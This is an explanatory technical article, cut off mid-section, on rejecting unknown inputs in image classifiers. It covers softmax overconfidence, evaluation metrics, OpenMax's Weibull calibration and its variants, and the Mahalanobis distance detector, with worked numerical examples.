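# Rejecting unknown inputs with Mahalanobis distance and Weibull tail models: how OpenMax-style calibration works and where it breaks

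## Why does a classifier need a way to say "none of these"?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Its makers choose these known classes, collect labelled examples of each, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. Nothing in this procedure provides for a picture of anything else. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a digit classifier that receives a letter and still outputs one of the ten digits. The letter is an unknown input, meaning one that belongs to no known class.

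One family of methods for rejecting unknown inputs is post-hoc, meaning it works on a trained neural network without retraining it. These methods measure how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from the typical representation of each known class, compare that distance with the largest distances seen in training, and reject inputs that fall too far out. The network already attaches a probability to every answer, but the way it computes that probability makes it unreliable for detecting unknown inputs.

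### From picture to probability

A deep network first turns a picture into a feature vector, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. For each class, the last layer multiplies these numbers by that class's weights and adds up the products to get a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Take a network with three known classes (cat, dog and truck) and a feature vector of only two numbers, (2, 1). Let the weights be (1, 2) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (0, 1) for truck. The logit for cat is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. The logit for dog is 2 and the logit for truck is 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all three:

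probability of a class = exp(its logit) / (exp(cat logit) + exp(dog logit) + exp(truck logit))

The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for truck.

Because of the division, the three numbers always sum to 100%, so the largest can never fall below a third, whatever the picture shows. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and uses only the gaps between them. Subtracting 10 from each gives −6, −8 and −9, which is very little evidence for any class, yet the probabilities stay exactly the same because the factor exp(−10) cancels. This is why Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, say that softmax "by construction" cannot return the answer "none of the known classes".

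Large logits make the problem worse. Suppose a meaningless picture produces the feature vector (6, 3), which points in the same direction as the cat's but is three times as long. The logits become 12, 6 and 3, and the probability of cat rises to 99.7%. Nothing in the calculation checks whether a picture of a real cat has ever produced a vector that long.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, a very common design in which each unit passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies a single linear formula, plus a constant, within each. An input moved straight outward from the origin eventually stays in one region. From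 there on, the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the distance, and for almost every direction the top probability tends to 100%. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that outer region, and ordinary training would hardly ever make them identical. Thresholding the output does not help, since these inputs have the highest confidence.

Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale a picture outward forever, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably built extra class, added to the network, comes to dominate the original ones far from the data. That guarantee applies at a great distance, but most unknown inputs a deployed system receives are ordinary pictures.

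### Confident answers to nonsense

A classifier can be highly confident about unknown inputs even when their pixel values are within the normal range. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier, and its top probability averaged 91%.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found more extreme cases. They mutated images at random and kept those the network scored highest for some class. In fewer than 50 rounds, this produced static that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds its median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes yielded images above 99%. When the researchers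 evolved patterns with symmetry and repetition instead, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Most of these "fooling images" are unrecognisable to people.

Their leading explanation is geometric. A classifier learns borders between classes and assigns everything on a class's side of the border to that class, including a vast region where no training example fell. An image deep inside that region gets high confidence because it is far from the border, but it may be just as far from every real member of the class. If that explanation is right, measuring distance to the training examples would supply information that the softmax output lacks.

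Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* shows how a simple threshold on softmax probability can fail. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark got a probability of 0.57 for its class, while a fooling image got 0.98 for the same class. Any cut-off low enough to accept the shark would also accept the fooling image. A cut-off between 0.25 and 0.57 would, however, have rejected an ordinary photograph of a different fish, which the network also labelled a hammerhead but with a probability of only 0.25.

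An "other" class trained on examples of what to reject covers only things that resemble those examples, and nobody can collect examples of everything. Nguyen and colleagues trained such a class on their fooling images. It helped a good deal on ImageNet, where the median confidence of newly evolved images dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. It did nothing on digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining, perhaps because the patterns are harder to tell from digits than from photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but could not reliably place hamsters and mice.

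### Unsure, unknown, or merely altered

Engineers let classifiers abstain long before deep learning, using what is called classification with a reject option. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, warn against confusing this older method with the rejection of unknown classes. The older method still assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes, and it abstains when the choice among them is too uncertain.

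In the toy network, a picture halfway between cat and dog might have logits of 5, 5 and 0, which softmax turns into 49.8% each for cat and dog. The classifier is uncertain about this picture even though it belongs on the list of classes, while the meaningless picture gets 99.7% for cat and doesn't belong on the list. Real data contain both kinds. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs showing several objects, for which more than one label is right, get markedly higher uncertainty than other photographs from the same collection. A rule that rejects uncertain inputs rejects these photographs and accepts meaningless pictures that the classifier labels confidently.

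Two research fields study unknown inputs, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Open-set recognition, as *OpenOOD* (2022) defines it, requires a classifier to label inputs from the known classes accurately and to detect inputs from classes absent in training. Researchers typically test it by splitting one dataset, such as by training on six of the ten digits and holding back the other four. Tests of OOD detection typically take the unknown inputs from a different dataset. Researchers might train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and test it with pictures of house numbers or textures. The fields have developed mostly apart, but they differ largely in how they test methods. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that those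 that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the two ideas in this subject to different fields. OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2015–16, came from open-set recognition. It fits a Weibull curve to distances from each class's average and uses that curve to estimate a probability of "unknown". The Mahalanobis detector came from OOD detection, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It scores an input by its distance to the closest class centre, measured in units of the data's spread.

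Unknown inputs also range from near unknowns, which look much like a known class, to far unknowns, which plainly do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) counts classes from the sister dataset CIFAR-100 as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers and textures as far. The boundary is a judgement that depends on the known classes. Bisgin and colleagues built one test in which the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown inputs are vehicles, food and devices, and another in which the unknown inputs are other four-legged animals. A detector can get excellent results on the first test but mediocre results on the second.

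A picture can also change while still belonging to a known class, as with a blurred dog, a cartoon dog, or a scan from another hospital's machine. Researchers call this covariate shift, and they call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. Some use "OOD" for both, which causes confusion because the right response differs. An airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label, so rejection is the only good outcome. The blurred dog is still a dog, and Li and colleagues argue that many users would prefer a classifier that copes with the blur to one that flags it. Both kinds of shift can occur at once in real deployments. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested methods that update a network on corrupted images while unknown classes also appear, and found that current methods struggle to stay accurate on the known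 classes and still reject the unknown ones.

### How to measure a detector

A detector gives each input a score, higher for inputs that look known, and accepts those above a threshold. The most common measure of a detector's quality, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

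AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so softmax can do fairly well on it even when its confidence is too high. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, the noise got 91% average confidence, but real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC for separating the two was 0.90. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collected published results for the top softmax probability used as a detector, and most of the AUROCs lie between 0.78 and 0.99. The top softmax probability is a poor estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, but it ranks inputs well enough to be the baseline that more elaborate methods have to beat.

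FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues report that detectors using scores computed from the logits accept an average of more than 60% of unknown inputs at this threshold.

Neither measure registers whether an accepted input gets the right label. A detector could have a perfect AUROC on a network that calls every cat a dog. Dhamija and colleagues therefore introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which plots two quantities against each other as the threshold moves:

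- the correct classification rate, the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly;
- the false positive rate, the share of unknown inputs that it accepts as any known class.

At the loosest threshold, the correct classification rate equals the network's ordinary accuracy, but it can fall sharply as the threshold gets stricter. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on digits and tested it with Devanagari characters as unknown inputs, rejecting inputs with a plain softmax threshold. When the threshold let through one Devanagari character in ten, the system still classified 90% of digits correctly. At one in a hundred the rate was 7.8%, and at one in a thousand it was zero.

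A method with a higher AUROC can still be the worse choice when the threshold is strict. Below are invented scores for two methods, each on five known and five unknown inputs. The example assumes that the network labels all the known inputs correctly.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of known inputs | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.35, 0.30 |
| Scores of unknown inputs | 0.95, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.20 |
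| AUROC | 20 of 25 pairs = 0.80 | 17 of 25 pairs = 0.68 |
| Unknown inputs accepted when all known inputs are | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Known inputs accepted when no unknown input is | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Method A ranks 20 of the 25 possible known–unknown pairs correctly, and B ranks 17. A also has the lower FPR95, which with five known inputs is measured at the threshold that accepts all five. But A gives its highest score, 0.95, to an unknown input, so a threshold high enough to prevent any false acceptance makes A reject every known input too. Under the same requirement, B still accepts three of the five known inputs. If the network had mislabelled one of those three, B's correct classification rate would drop from 60% to 40%, but its AUROC would stay at 0.68.

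The same reversal happens with real networks. In Bisgin and colleagues' test with dog breeds against vehicles, food and devices, a detector using the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.920 for OpenMax. When 10% of unknown inputs were accepted, the largest-logit detector classified 65.6% of known inputs correctly and OpenMax classified 61.6%. OpenMax did better when fewer unknown inputs were accepted, with 55.4% against 50.3% at 1% and 27.9% against 14.2% at 0.1%.

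For this reason, Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" judging open-set systems by AUROC. They also object to reducing the OSCR curve to the area under it, since some methods give so many inputs the maximum score that their curves never reach low false-acceptance rates. Papers now usually report several metrics together. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026), for example, reports AUROC, FPR95, a single OSCR figure and accuracy on the known classes. A user who knows how many false acceptances are tolerable can do better by reading the OSCR curve at that point.

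## How does OpenMax turn distance from a class centre into a probability of "unknown"?

OpenMax replaces the softmax step at the end of a trained classifier with a version that has one extra outcome, "unknown". Bendale and Boult describe it as two algorithms. The first runs once, after training, and records the centre of each known class and how far the outlying examples fall from it. The second runs on every new input, lowering the logits of the leading classes according to the input's distance from their centres and adding the amount removed to a new logit for "unknown".

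### Recording where each class lies

Algorithm 1 handles one known class at a time:

1. Run the class's training examples through the network and keep only those it classifies correctly. In the notes to their released code, Bendale and Boult give an ImageNet class where 1,224 of 1,300 images survive this step.
2. Average the vectors of these examples to get the class centre.
3. Measure each example's distance from the centre, take the largest distances, and fit a Weibull curve to them. The number taken is the tail size, which was 20 in the original experiment.

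The first step matters because a cat that the network mistakes for a dog has a dog-like vector, which would pull the cat centre towards the dogs.

The third step relies on LibMR, a software library for deciding when a value is too large or too small to be normal. The reason for choosing a Weibull curve comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values. The curve has three parameters, called shift, scale and shape, and it turns any distance into a Weibull score between 0 and 1:

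Weibull score = 1 − exp(−((distance − shift) / scale)^shape)

The score is 0 for distances below the shift and climbs towards 1 above it, at a rate that depends on the scale and shape. Each class gets its own curve because a distance that is ordinary for a spread-out class may be extreme for a tightly clustered one.

In the original method, the vectors are the logits. Bendale and Boult call the logit layer the "penultimate layer", a term that usually means the layer before the logits. For a network with 1,000 known classes, each picture is therefore a point with 1,000 coordinates, one per class.

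Bendale and Boult chose logit space because related classes tend to respond together. A photograph of a great white shark also raises the logits for tiger sharks, hammerheads and whales, but not those for birds or baseballs, and the class centre captures this pattern. A fooling image evolved to raise one logit usually leaves the related logits at atypical values, so it lies far from the centre even though its top logit is high. In one of their examples, softmax gives a fooling image a probability of 1.00 of being a baseball. OpenMax lowers this to 0.00, while a real baseball stays at 0.94.

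The distance is a weighted mix of Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance between two points, and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. In the toy network of the previous section, the cat picture had logits of (4, 2, 1) and the meaningless picture had (12, 6, 3). If (4, 2, 1) were the cat centre, the meaningless picture would have a cosine distance of 0, because the two vectors point in the same direction, but a Euclidean distance of about 9.2. A detector that used only cosine distance would therefore fail to flag the meaningless picture.

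Two systems described as "OpenMax" may measure distance in different spaces, because later versions don't always keep these choices. *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which identifies radio transmitters from their signals, uses the same kind of mixed distance but takes the vectors from a layer before the logits. The reimplementation in the pytorch-ood library (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*) still uses the logits.

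### Moving part of each logit to "unknown"

Algorithm 2 begins by sorting the known classes by their logits and picking the α highest, where α (alpha) is a number the user sets. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For each of these classes, measure the input's distance from the class centre and look up the Weibull score.
2. Multiply the score by a rank weight. With α = 3, the weights are 1 for the top class, 2/3 for the second and 1/3 for the third.
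3. Reduce the class's logit by the resulting share. All other classes keep their logits.
4. Add up everything removed. The sum is the logit for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the revised logits and the new one together.
6. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

In symbols, the two new quantities are:

revised logit = logit × (1 − rank weight × Weibull score)

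unknown logit = sum of (logit × rank weight × Weibull score) over the top α classes

The total of all the logits stays the same, since whatever one class loses, "unknown" gains.

OpenMax uses rank weights because distance from a class centre is informative only for classes the input could plausibly belong to. An ordinary cat picture is far from the truck centre, but this does not suggest that it shows something unknown. For the same reason, OpenMax uses distances to the centres of the classes with the highest logits, whereas the Mahalanobis detector searches for the closest centre.

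OpenMax combines the Weibull score with the logits, so it can still assign an input to a class with a very high logit when the Weibull score is moderate. Bendale and Boult also considered simply rejecting any input whose Weibull score exceeds a fixed limit, but they thought the limit was too hard to set because the right value depends on unknown inputs that nobody has seen yet.

The probability threshold in the last step rejects inputs whose highest class probability is low. In one example from the OpenMax paper, softmax labels a photograph of rocks a baseball with a probability of 0.15. The distance step doesn't lower this probability, which rises slightly to 0.17 under OpenMax, but a threshold of 0.2 would still reject the photograph.

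Subtracting from logits can also change which known class comes first. If the top class loses a large share of its logit and the second a small one, they may swap places, so OpenMax can confuse two known classes that softmax told apart. Bendale and Boult report a photograph of a police van that softmax labelled correctly with a probability of 0.65 and OpenMax labelled an ambulance with a probability of 0.45.

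### A worked example

Suppose an input has logits of 10, 4 and 2 for three known classes, and α is 3. Plain softmax gives class 1 a probability of 99.7%. Suppose also that the Weibull curve for class 1 has shift 5, scale 2 and shape 1.5, and that the input's Weibull scores for classes 2 and 3 are 0.9 and 1.

Let the input lie at a distance of 8 from the centre of class 1. The distance beyond the shift is 3, which is 1.5 times the scale. Raising 1.5 to the power 1.5 gives 1.84, and exp(−1.84) is 0.16, so the Weibull score is 0.84. The rest is multiplication:

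| | Logit | Rank weight | Weibull score | Share removed | Revised logit | Passed to "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.59 | 8.41 |
| Class 2 | 4 | 2/3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Class 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The unknown logit is 8.41 + 2.40 + 0.67 = 11.47. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 99.99%, and OpenMax rejects the input.

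A second input has the same three logits but lies at a distance of 5.5. Two inputs with identical logits are at the same point in logit space, so their distances can differ only if they are measured in an earlier layer, as in Wang, Liu and colleagues' version. The distance beyond the shift is 0.5, a quarter of the scale, and the Weibull score falls to 0.12. Class 1 keeps a logit of 8.82, and "unknown" gets 4.24. Softmax gives class 1 a probability of 98.9% and "unknown" 1.0%, so OpenMax accepts the input.

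Class 1 and "unknown" are equally probable at a distance of about 6.1, where the Weibull score of class 1 is only 0.35. This happens before the score reaches 0.5 because "unknown" also receives 3.07 of activation from classes 2 and 3, however close the input is to centre 1.

### The printed formula and the released code

Anyone who programs OpenMax directly from the paper will get a different method. Line 3 of Algorithm 2, in both the preprint and the published version, gives the factor that multiplies the logit of the class ranked *i* as:

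1 − ((α − i) / α) × exp(−((distance − shift) / scale)^shape)

(The printed formula subtracts the shift from the input rather than from its distance to the centre, but the text makes clear that the curve applies to the distance.) The problem is the exponential, which equals one minus the Weibull score and so is close to 1 for an input near the centre and close to 0 for one far away. As printed, the formula shrinks the top logit of a typical input and barely changes that of a distant one.

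The rank weights in print are also lower than those in the example. For α = 3, the fraction (α − i)/α gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Applied exactly as printed to the same two inputs, the algorithm reverses both decisions:

| | Distance 5.5 | Distance 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula used in the example | accepted: class 1 has 98.9% | rejected: "unknown" has 99.99% |
| Formula as printed | rejected: "unknown" has 77.9% | accepted: class 1 has 99.2% |

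Bendale and Boult can't have meant this, because they describe the rank weights as scaling the Weibull score and say they aim to reject inputs far from the training data. But the slip recurs in their proof, where the share passed to "unknown" falls as the distance grows.

Their released code differs from the paper. It multiplies each logit by one minus the product of the Weibull score and the rank weight, as in the example. A user quotes this line in *Unable to reproduce the result* (singhharmeet, 2017), a discussion on the code's web page that singhharmeet opened after getting a probability of around 90% for a fooling image. Other users disagreed about whether the code or the paper was wrong. Two proposed changing the code to match the paper. Another pointed out that the top class would then lose its whole logit when its probability of being an outlier is zero, and concluded that the error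 was in the paper. The arithmetic above supports that conclusion, though it doesn't explain the 90%. singhharmeet had also replaced a data file and edited the script to make it run.

*VAEMax* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an independent version of OpenMax that detects unknown attacks in network traffic, supports the same reading. Its formula subtracts a share proportional to the Weibull score, as the code does. The two best-known variants of OpenMax, described below, reprint the exponential form in their algorithms, so we can't tell from their printed formulas which calculation produced their results.

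The mistake in the rank weights does less harm. With the code's form and the printed weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, OpenMax would still reject the distant input, giving "unknown" a probability of 90% instead of 99.99%. But it would never reduce the logit of the lowest-ranked of the α classes, and with α = 1 it would not change any logits. Weights that start at 1 avoid both problems.

### Negative logits and crowded runners-up

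OpenMax multiplies logits by a number between 0 and 1, which lowers a positive logit but raises a negative one towards zero. Suppose class 2 has a logit of −4 and OpenMax removes 60% of it. The logit rises to −1.6, so the input's distance from the class centre has made the class more probable. The removed amount is −2.4, which lowers the unknown logit.

If all the logits are negative, OpenMax's adjustment can favour the known classes over "unknown". Subtracting 12 from each logit in the example gives −2, −8 and −10. The gaps between them haven't changed, so softmax still gives class 1 a probability of 99.7%. With the input at a distance of 8 and all Weibull scores unchanged, the revised logits are −0.32, −3.2 and −6.67, and the unknown logit is −9.8. OpenMax now accepts the input as class 1 with a probability of 94.5%, although it rejected the same input before the subtraction.

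Ordinary softmax training doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit could change which inputs OpenMax rejects, even though the network's answers and the Euclidean distances between logit vectors would stay the same. A network with 1,000 classes and α = 10 is less exposed, since its ten highest logits are more likely to be positive. With few classes, α may cover all of them, including those with negative logits.

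Large positive logits among the runners-up cause the opposite error. The unknown logit is a sum, so many small contributions can outweigh one large logit. For example, suppose α = 10, the top class has a logit of 10, and nine runners-up have logits of 3 each. If the input lies exactly at the centre of the top class and far from the other nine, the top class keeps its full logit and each of the others has a Weibull score of 1. The rank weights of the runners-up run from 0.9 down to 0.1 and add up to 4.5, so the unknown logit is 3 × 4.5 = 13.5. OpenMax then gives "unknown" a probability of 97% and rejects the input, even though it lies at the centre of a known class.

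Something similar may have happened in Qiu and colleagues' version, which revises the logits of all known classes. It classed every traffic flow as unknown until they multiplied the share removed from each logit by a damping factor. In Bendale and Boult's examples, real photographs keep nearly the same probability as before, which suggests that the next-highest-scoring classes were mostly related ones whose centres were not far away.

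### The original ImageNet experiment

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that picks the right class for about 57% of ImageNet's validation pictures. They used a ready-trained copy and gave it 80,000 images:

- 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes;
- 15,000 photographs from about 360 classes that were in ImageNet's 2010 competition but not in the 2012 one;
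- 15,000 fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues.

The network processed ten crops of each picture. Each crop position had its own class centres and Weibull curves, and the final probabilities were averages over the ten crops.

Their measure was the F-measure, which combines correct answers with two kinds of error in a single number between 0 and 1:

F-measure = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong answers on known images + unknown images accepted)

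OpenMax scored 0.595, while a linear open-set classifier that Bendale and Boult trained on the same logits scored 0.407. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly (4.3%) than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more (12.3%) than the plain network, which can't reject anything. Adding a softmax threshold to the plain network therefore gives about two thirds of OpenMax's improvement.

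Half of the unknown inputs were fooling images, and Bendale and Boult say that OpenMax is much better at rejecting these than photographs of unknown classes. A test with photographs alone would probably have shown a smaller gain. They used a sample of unknown photographs to help choose the threshold, α and the tail size, so although OpenMax needs no retraining, their setup still needs some examples of what to reject.

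Bendale and Boult varied the settings one at a time. Raising α from 5 to 10 increased the F-measure, but raising it further brought almost no gain. They think this is because the logits of lower-ranked classes are too small to make a difference. The best tail size was 20.

The choice of distance mattered little. The mix of Euclidean and cosine distance did best, Euclidean distance alone was very close, and cosine distance alone was slightly worse. The small gap for cosine distance is a little surprising, because it can't detect an input that lies in the right direction but much too far from the origin. Perhaps few of the test images were like that. OpenMax beat thresholded softmax with all three distances.

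These results showed that the idea could work on a large network, but they come from a single, long-outdated network design. They are better evidence of how the parts of OpenMax affect one another than of how well it would perform on a current model.

### Generating examples of the unknown

OpenMax computes the logit for "unknown" entirely from the amounts it subtracts from the known classes' logits. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) introduces G-OpenMax, a variant meant to help the network learn what unknown inputs look like. G-OpenMax makes artificial examples with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

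The GAN takes a class code as input and generates a picture of that class. After training on the known classes, it receives blends of several codes and generates pictures that mix features of those classes. The ordinary classifier then labels each picture. If the label differs from the class with the largest share in the blend, the picture becomes a training example of "unknown".

G-OpenMax uses these pictures to train a second classifier that has one more class than the first. "Unknown" now has its own logit, class centre and Weibull curve, like any other class. The rest follows OpenMax, except that the algorithm no longer needs to collect the removed amounts to form a logit for "unknown". G-OpenMax is not a post-hoc method, because it requires training a GAN and a new classifier.

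Ge and colleagues compared G-OpenMax with OpenMax on handwritten digits from MNIST, with six known classes and four unknown, and on handwritten symbols from HASYv2, with 60 known classes and 35 unknown. G-OpenMax had a higher F-measure on both datasets, and with the best threshold it recognised nearly 10 percentage points more of the unknown inputs. After training on the digits 2 to 7, the GAN generated shapes resembling the unseen digits 8 and 9.

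One of their comparisons raises the question of how much the Weibull step contributes. On MNIST, a plain softmax classifier trained on the same generated images did about as well as OpenMax, without using distances to class centres. Combining the generated images with OpenMax did better than either alone.

On ImageNet, G-OpenMax gave no obvious improvement. The blended pictures looked unrealistic or collapsed into a single class, which Ge and colleagues attribute to ImageNet classes having too few features in common. Their method assumes that unknown classes are built from the same features as known ones, and they excluded objects from other datasets. Digits meet that assumption much better than photographs do. A detector trained to reject odd digits won't necessarily reject a picture of a truck.

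### Replacing distances with the other classes' logits

In *MetaMax*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) removed the class centres because they were concerned that when training data are scarce, a few large distances may misrepresent the class and distort its Weibull curve. Each training picture gives OpenMax only one distance, but it also has a logit for every class it does not belong to, so with six known classes there are five such logits per picture.

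MetaMax pools these "non-match" logits over all the training pictures of a class and fits a Weibull curve to the highest of them. The curve for cats describes how high the logits of other classes get when the picture shows a cat. For a new input, MetaMax skips the class with the highest logit and revises the next-highest logits using their classes' curves. As in OpenMax, the amounts removed add up to the unknown logit, and a softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities.

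Lyu and colleagues justify dropping the centres with a plot from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. For pictures of the digit 4, a higher logit for the digit 3 goes with a greater distance from the centre of the 4s, so the logits carry some of the same information as the distance. But the plot covers only one pair of classes, and Bendale and Boult had considered and rejected fitting curves to individual logits. Fooling images can produce a high logit far from any training data, so a curve fitted to logits does not guarantee that accepted inputs are close to the known classes.

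Because MetaMax leaves the top logit untouched, it can reject an input only when the logits of the runners-up add up to more than the top logit. In the worked example, the runners-up have logits of 4 and 2, so the unknown logit could reach at most 6, while the top class would still have 10. MetaMax could not reject that input at any distance, and its algorithm has no separate probability threshold that could reject it instead. This makes MetaMax a poor defence against images designed to produce one very high logit.

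The published tests don't include such images. Lyu and colleagues held back classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and tested three network designs. MetaMax had a higher F-measure than OpenMax in all twelve combinations, by between 0.024 and 0.066. These are the results for one of the networks, DenseNet:

| | Softmax | OpenMax | MetaMax |
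|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.813 |
| SVHN | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.547 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.512 | 0.627 | 0.683 |

The softmax column is a weak baseline. The softmax curve for detecting the unknown class is no better than chance, so Lyu and colleagues seem to have used softmax without a rejection threshold. The comparison between OpenMax and MetaMax is more informative, and MetaMax performs consistently but modestly better.

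MetaMax was also insensitive to its tail size. On CIFAR-10, its F-measure stayed at about 0.711 whether it fitted the Weibull curve to the 2 or the 30 highest logits. This stability is convenient for users, but it may also mean that the curve's exact shape has little influence on MetaMax's decisions.

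## What does the Mahalanobis distance measure that ordinary distance misses?

OpenMax uses Euclidean distance, which weights every direction equally. A difference of one unit from the cat centre counts the same whether cat pictures often vary that much in that direction or almost never do. The Mahalanobis distance scales each deviation by the spread of the data in its direction. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936 while comparing skull measurements.

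### Measuring in units of spread

Suppose a network describes each picture by two features, and the cat centre is at (0, 0). Across cat pictures, the first feature has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. Variance is the average squared deviation from the centre. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the size of a typical deviation, which is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. Dividing by the standard deviations reverses the order of these two inputs:

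| Input | Euclidean distance | Rescaled coordinates | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | (0, 3) | 3 |

If both features follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), about 13% of cat pictures fall more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on the first feature, but only 0.3% fall more than 3 from the mean on the second. So the input (0, 1.5) is the more suspicious of the two, even though it is closer by Euclidean distance.

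Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation misses how features vary together. If the same cloud of cat pictures is rotated by 45 degrees, so that it stretches along the diagonal where both features are equal, each feature has a standard deviation of about 1.46. The input (1, −1) is within one standard deviation on both features, but it is unusual because the two features normally rise and fall together. Its Mahalanobis distance is 2.83. The input (2, 2) is twice as far away in Euclidean terms, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.41 because it follows that pattern.

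The general formula handles both cases:

squared Mahalanobis distance = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the input's feature vector, m is the class centre and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that holds the variance of each feature and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, is the matrix counterpart of dividing by the variances. *ReMaD* (2026) explains that the result equals the Euclidean distance after "whitening", a transformation that removes the correlations between features and gives each of them a variance of 1. Whitening makes the stretched cloud round, so Euclidean distance is then the right measure.

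### The detector: class centres and one shared covariance

Kimin Lee and colleagues built the Mahalanobis detector on this distance in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Its basic form has three steps:

1. Compute each class centre from the training examples' feature vectors.
2. Subtract from every training vector the centre of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix from all the differences. This is the shared covariance.
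3. For a new input, compute the Mahalanobis distance to every class centre and keep the smallest. Reject the input if this distance exceeds a threshold.

Unlike OpenMax, the detector makes no use of the logits, and it doesn't discard training examples that the network misclassifies.

Sharing one covariance matrix assumes that every class has a cloud of the same shape and orientation, centered in a different place. Sharing also provides more data for estimating the matrix. A network with 2,048 features needs a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 pictures per class. A matrix computed from fewer pictures than features has no inverse, which the distance formula requires, so the formula would not work with a separate matrix for each class. Pooling 1,000 classes gives 1.3 million pictures, though errors in estimating the matrix can still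 matter.

The design also makes it easy to add a class. If an operator finds that many rejected inputs belong to the same new class, they only have to compute a centre for that class and update the covariance matrix. Lee and colleagues added half of the CIFAR-100 classes to a network trained on the other half. On a measure that combines accuracy on old and new classes, their method scored 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for retraining the softmax layer and 32.9% for choosing the nearest centre by Euclidean distance.

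### Why Gaussian classes lead to softmax, but not the reverse

Lee and colleagues justified the detector by a link between Gaussian distributions and softmax. Suppose that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the covariance Σ. The density of a class at a point x, meaning how thickly its examples cluster there, is then:

density = constant × exp(−½ × squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the class centre)

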